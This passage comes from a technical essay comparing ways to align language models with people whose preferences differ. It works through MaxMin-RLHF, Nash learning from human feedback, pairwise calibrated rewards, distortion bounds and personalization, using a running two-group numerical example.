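| A target for each group, mixed by group size | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Average of the groups' rewards | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Equilibrium of majority comparisons | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
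| A target matched to each user's group | 60% | 40% | 0% | 3 | 3 |

Mixing answers by group size and matching answers to each user's group produce the same overall proportions, but only matching gives every user their favourite answer. A developer who checked only how often the model gave each answer could not tell the two methods apart.

### Finding the groups

Chakraborty and colleagues use an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm to look for groups. It repeatedly assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each reward model on the choices of the people in its group. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the algorithm had every user in the right group after the fourth round.

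The algorithm needs data that identifies which choices came from the same person. If both groups in the example follow the Bradley–Terry model, 95% of the majority and 5% of the minority choose X over Y. Given accurate reward models, one such comparison is enough to assign 95% of people to the correct group. But learning those reward models requires more than one choice per person, because a single anonymous choice can't show that people who prefer X to Y also tend to prefer Z to Y.

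Once the groups are known, the developer can train a policy for each and pick one at random for each answer, with probability proportional to group size. This gives the linear pool. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trains such a mixture directly, using a version of EM that assigns each comparison a probability of belonging to each component. Its convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the best mixture.

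*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work showing that pairwise choices alone may not separate the groups, and that richer feedback, such as comparisons among three answers, may be necessary. The three 60/40 votes in the example would also result if 40% of people ranked the answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, 20% ranked them X, Z, Y, and 40% ranked them Z, Y, X. Nobody would then put Y first, whereas 40% of the original population do. Asking people to pick the best of the three would distinguish the two populations.

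### Rewards that split as people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a small set of weighted reward functions that matches how people split on every pair of answers, rather than trying to recover the real groups. If 60% of people prefer X to Y, the rewards that score X higher should have 60% of the weight. They call this pairwise calibration and measure the error by the average squared difference between the two shares.

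The method requires several people to judge each pair and the dataset to record how many chose each option, but it doesn't require a record of who made each choice. Many datasets keep only the majority's choice.

A few rewards can approximate a population's choices well. If a developer could copy the rewards of k randomly chosen people, the squared error on a pair with true share p would average p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. However, Halpern and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption, that finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with the exact shares known.

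In practice they build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first on the observed shares, train the next on the remaining error, and then readjust all the weights. They did this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores instead of human judgements. On new prompts, two to four rewards were often enough to beat the best possible single deterministic reward, and the gains tapered off at around six.

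That baseline is easy to beat because it turns a single reward's ranking of two answers into a predicted vote of 100% to 0%. Its squared error on a pair with a 60/40 vote is at least 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicted 60% would have no error. The experiment shows that a few fixed rankings can reproduce a divided vote, but not that they predict it better than ordinary reward models do. Halpern and colleagues also found that the rewards in each set ranked sampled answers differently, but they did not train a policy for each reward.

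A calibrated set could include extreme views, so they show how to remove rewards that conflict with people's choices unusually often without losing much calibration. This safeguard can also remove a minority's reward. If 10% of people made the opposite choice from everyone else on every pair, their reward would conflict with a random person's choice 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's reward.

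Calibration also can't determine the proportions of a model's answers. The two populations with the same votes each have a perfectly calibrated set of rewards, but sampling from one set gives Y 40% of the time and sampling from the other never gives Y. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine how often people would rank an answer first.

### One policy for the average reward

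Information about groups can also help a developer find a single compromise. For Shirali and colleagues, that compromise is the Boltzmann target of the average reward rather than a mixture. They ask how much information training needs beyond anonymous comparisons, which can't identify that target.

Their cheapest method needs pairs of comparisons made by the same person. From these, a model learns how often one person would make two given choices, which reveals how much people's reward gaps vary. The method then corrects the choice probabilities in the DPO loss for that variation:

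P(y2 ≻ y1) ≈ σ(h) + ½ · σ''(h) · V,

where h is the average reward gap that the policy implies, V is the estimated variance of the gap across people, and σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function.

The correction is only approximate. If both groups in the two-group example follow the Bradley–Terry model, 48.6% of people choose X over Z. The average rewards alone predict 45.0%, and the correction raises this to 46.8%. The groups disagree more about X and Y, and 59.1% of people choose X over Y. Here the correction lowers the prediction from 64.6% to 52.1%, which overshoots the true share and leaves a slightly larger error.

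If every group gives a choice on each pair, the average reward gap can be recovered exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all groups agree. Each person's odds of choosing y2 over y1 are the exponential of their reward gap, so the odds of a unanimous vote for y2 against a unanimous vote for y1 are the exponential of the summed gaps. The log of these odds, divided by the number of groups, is the average gap.

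The method wastes a lot of data. If three majority members and two minority members represented the example's 60/40 split, all five would agree on X against Z only 2% of the time, and on X against Y only 0.2%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every loss of this general kind that finds the right policy must discard the disagreements. They suggest instead training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO.

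They tested the unanimity method with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups that liked long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. But they redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three groups agreed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of discarding data.

### Protecting the worst-off group

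Chakraborty and colleagues use their groups differently. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the average reward of whichever group does worst, minus the KL penalty:

max over π of [ min over groups u of E[r_u(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ].

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward.

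In the two-group example, the optimum is the Boltzmann target for the equally weighted average of the two groups' rewards, which is 1.5 for X and Y and 2 for Z. At β = 0.25, this gives X and Y 11% each and Z 79%. Group sizes don't matter, so the result would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population. This protects small groups, but it also gives a handful of people with unusual ratings as much influence as everyone else.

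The method has to compare the groups' reward scores, but pairwise choices can't determine the constant added to each group's scores. If the minority's reward model scored every answer 1 lower, the minority would seem worse off. The optimal policy under a very weak penalty would then change from always giving Z to giving Z two thirds of the time and Y one third, although nobody's choices had changed. Measuring each group's gain over the reference policy would remove this problem, but the scale would still matter. If the minority's scores doubled, the minority would seem better off, and the optimal policy would give X 40% of the time and Z 60%. For this reason, Shirali and colleagues reject max-min aggregation.

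In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the data came from a group that wanted positive film reviews and 20% from a group that wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The majority did not care about length, so neither group had to give anything up in this test.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu2-7B on the preferences of three pairs of groups that GPT-4 simulated. GPT-4 then used each group's preferences to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's answers that GPT-4 rated higher, averaged over the three pairs.

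| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 |

The smaller group does much better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward trained on 10:1 data. But MaxMin-RLHF's separate reward models appear to come from evenly divided users, so the closest comparison is with a single reward trained on 1:1 data, where the advantage is about 4 points. Each of the scores compared comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points.

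### Winning a majority against every rival

Another approach avoids rewards altogether. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy whose answers at least half of people, on average, prefer to those of any other policy:

π* = argmax over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

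Here P(π ≻ π') is the average share of people who prefer an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π'. The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to maximize this share for their own policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory that chooses an answer at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities beats on average. They recommend the rule because it always chooses an answer that beats every other in a majority vote, if one exists.

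When majority preferences form a cycle, the rule gives a lottery over more than one answer. In the earlier cycle, X beats Y by 30 percentage points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 20. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives X 50%, Y 20% and Z 30%. Every answer wins exactly half the vote against this lottery. The fitted Bradley–Terry reward would instead lead to always choosing Y.

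The lottery doesn't represent people in proportion, however. Y is the favourite of 35% of people but gets only 20%.

Duplicating an answer also doesn't change its total probability in a maximal lottery. If a second copy of Y joins the cycle, the two copies share Y's 20%. Duplication can, however, change which answer has the highest fitted reward. With all pairs equally common, X now beats two copies of Y instead of one, and it overtakes Y as the highest-scoring answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a related example with five people choosing a favourite colour. Three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. If green joins the list and only the two red supporters rank it above blue, red gets the highest Borda score, but the maximal lottery still always chooses blue.

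When one answer beats every other by majority vote, the equilibrium always gives that answer, whatever the minority prefers. In the two-group example, X beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%, so the equilibrium is always X. A 51% majority would have the same effect, but if support for X's side fell to 49%, the equilibrium would switch to always Y. The equilibrium can therefore change abruptly as the mix of people changes. Munos and colleagues say that it changes smoothly, which is true of their cyclic example but not in general.

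The result also depends on how consistently people choose. If each group's ratings stayed the same but its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, Z would beat both X and Y, so the equilibrium would be to always choose Z.

### An exponential with a moving opponent

In practice, Nash learning includes a KL penalty for each player, and its solution is again a Boltzmann target. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, set out the argument. Suppose the opponent's policy π' is fixed. The other player then faces the ordinary RLHF problem, with the win rate P(y ≻ π') as the reward and τ as the penalty weight, so the best reply is π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ)/Z(x). The players have the same options and penalties, so at equilibrium they use the same policy:

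π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y ≻ π*)/τ ) / Z(x).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the KL terms make this equilibrium unique. IPO has the same formula with a fixed opponent. Here the opponent is π* itself, so the formula defines π* only implicitly.

In the two-group example with consistent choices and τ = 0.1, the solution gives X 58%, Y 17% and Z 25%. Their win rates against this mixture are 54%, 42% and 46%, and dividing these by τ, exponentiating and normalizing gives the same proportions again. At τ = 0.01, X gets 99.99%.

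The formula also shows how an exponential can produce a lottery at a small τ. In a cycle, an answer that becomes too common raises the win rate of the answer that beats it. This keeps the win rates nearly equal, so dividing their small differences by τ still gives moderate odds.

The same effect makes the equilibrium hard to reach. In the cycle, the best reply to a policy that always answers Y is X, the best reply to X is Z, and the best reply to Z is Y again. Guarantees for some self-play methods, which train a model against its own answers, therefore apply only to the average of all the policies produced during training. Keeping hundreds of copies of a large model to compute that average is impractical.

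Munos and colleagues address this with Nash-MD, in which the current policy competes against a geometric mixture of itself and the initial policy. They prove that the final policy approaches the regularized equilibrium. EGPO takes a trial step using win rates against the current policy, then returns to the current policy and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but more slowly when τ is smaller.

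Nash learning doesn't require data on who made each choice. It also depends less than RLHF on which answers developers compared, because a preference model compares two specific answers directly instead of giving each one a score relative to the rest. Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared in comparisons would change the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 Pew survey questions.

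We learn less about disagreement from the experiments than from the theory. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries with a single language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, so their results can't show how well the method would serve people who disagree.

### How much average satisfaction a method can lose

Voting theorists use a ratio called distortion to measure how much utility is lost by relying on votes instead of people's actual utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to preference fine-tuning. For a given population, the ratio is the highest average utility that any policy within the KL limit could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, assuming unlimited data. In the two-group example, always answering X instead of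 Z gives a ratio of 2/1.8, or about 1.11.

They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose x over y with probability σ(κ · (u(x) − u(y))). A larger κ means more consistent choices. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, the Bradley–Terry temperature, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight.)

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose κ is 10, and 9% of people give answer a a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 91% give a 0 and every other answer 0.02. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50/50, and a slight adjustment makes the split exact. If each person makes one comparison, no method can identify a, although its average utility is five times that of any other answer. In general, the best guarantee possible from such data is a distortion of

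(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is about κ/2 when κ is large.

Nash learning achieves this guarantee exactly. Its policy wins at least half the vote against any policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. For utilities between 0 and 1, Gölz and colleagues bound the win rate of x over y:

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ κ · ( L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y) ),

where U is average utility, L is ¼ and ℓ is (σ(κ) − ½)/κ. Averaging over answers from the Nash policy and the best policy makes the left side at least zero, so the best policy's utility can be at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's. That ratio is the bound above.

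For RLHF without a KL limit, the distortion lies between about κ and κ²/4 when κ is large. With a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially in κ. An example similar to theirs has three answers, a, b and c, and κ = 10. Two people in 10,000 assign a utility of 1 to b and 0 to both a and c. Everyone else assigns 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c. Average utility is therefore about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b.

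Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve c. Both a and b almost always lose to it, but b wins slightly more often (0.0245% of the time, compared with 0.0223% for a) because of its few enthusiasts. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a. If the reference policy practically never produces c and is evenly divided between a and b, a suitable KL limit restricts RLHF to those two. RLHF then chooses b, even though its average utility is 1/500 of a's.

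*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) is a reply to the original paper and shares an author with it. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy gives. For RLHF with clipped rewards, it shows that the distortion in a representative case grows roughly as κ · B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, the distortion is of order κ, which is the best possible up to a constant. Gölz and colleagues had left that case open.

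The two results are compatible because an exponential loss requires an enormous mismatch. In the three-answer example, c has by far the highest reward, so RLHF would move towards c if the KL limit allowed it. With a limit of log 2, the reference probability of c would have to be about 10⁻²⁵⁰ for the loss to reach even half of 500-fold. B would then be at least 570, and κ · B would be in the thousands.

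This is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons on their own model's answers than for those who reuse another model's data, because differences between the models accumulate over long texts. If the other model gives each token in a 400-token answer 1.5 times the probability that the reference policy does, the natural logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is about 162. Nash learning's guarantee doesn't depend on this mismatch, which is an advantage when reusing another model's data.

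However, distortion is a limited basis for choosing a target. It describes the worst-case population rather than a typical one, and it depends on where the zero point of the utility scale is set. If everyone in the two-group example rated every answer 7 points higher, the ratio between Z and X would fall from 1.11 to 1.02. Distortion also measures only average satisfaction, so a method can score well while a minority gets nothing.

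### Knowing who is asking

A model that knows which group a user belongs to doesn't have to divide its answers between groups. At β = 0.25, the majority's own target gives X 98% of the time and the minority's gives Y 98% of the time, so the model's answers still vary across the population even though each target is sharp.

The user might state a perspective, or the developer might infer one from earlier choices, though an uncertain inference may not be enough to act on. Let q be the probability that a user belongs to the majority. Answering X gives an expected rating of 3q, answering Y gives 3(1 − q), and answering Z always gives 2, so X is best only if q exceeds 2/3, and Y only if q is below 1/3. With no information beyond the group sizes, q is 0.6 and Z is best. If the user has previously chosen X over Y and both groups follow the Bradley–Terry model, q rises to 0.97 and X is best. Personalization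 also uses the average reward, but weights each group by the probability that this user belongs to it.

Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing among their separately trained policies to match the user's declared preference. They prefer this to asking one model to adopt a perspective, citing evidence that models asked to do so often give inconsistent or stereotyped responses. They recommend a small number of policies, partly because extreme personalization can create echo chambers. Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

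### When nobody can be asked

If the model has no information about the user, a random draw from the population often serves that person poorly, as in the fruit example. In the two-group example, both groups would do better with Z, and could do even better with an answer that described all three options and let them choose. Random draws make more sense when people see many outputs together, as with story ideas or images, and Halpern and colleagues recommend them mainly for creative work. On highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

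One advantage of a random draw over the compromise is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The developer picks a random person and gives the answer that person prefers, so a report matters only when its author is picked. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a group that could report its own ratings would gain by rating everything lower. A mixture of learned group policies only partly protects against misreporting, because a false report can change which group a person joins or what that group's policy learns.

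The case for a compromise also depends on a compromise answer being available. Without Z in the example, averaging the rewards leads to always answering X, which has the highest average rating, and the equilibrium of majority comparisons does the same. MaxMin-RLHF divides its answers evenly between X and Y, giving each group an average rating of 1.5, the most that both groups can have at once. The mixture divides them 60 to 40, and only it gives each group influence in proportion to its size. No policy can have all three properties, and more comparisons would not remove the conflict.
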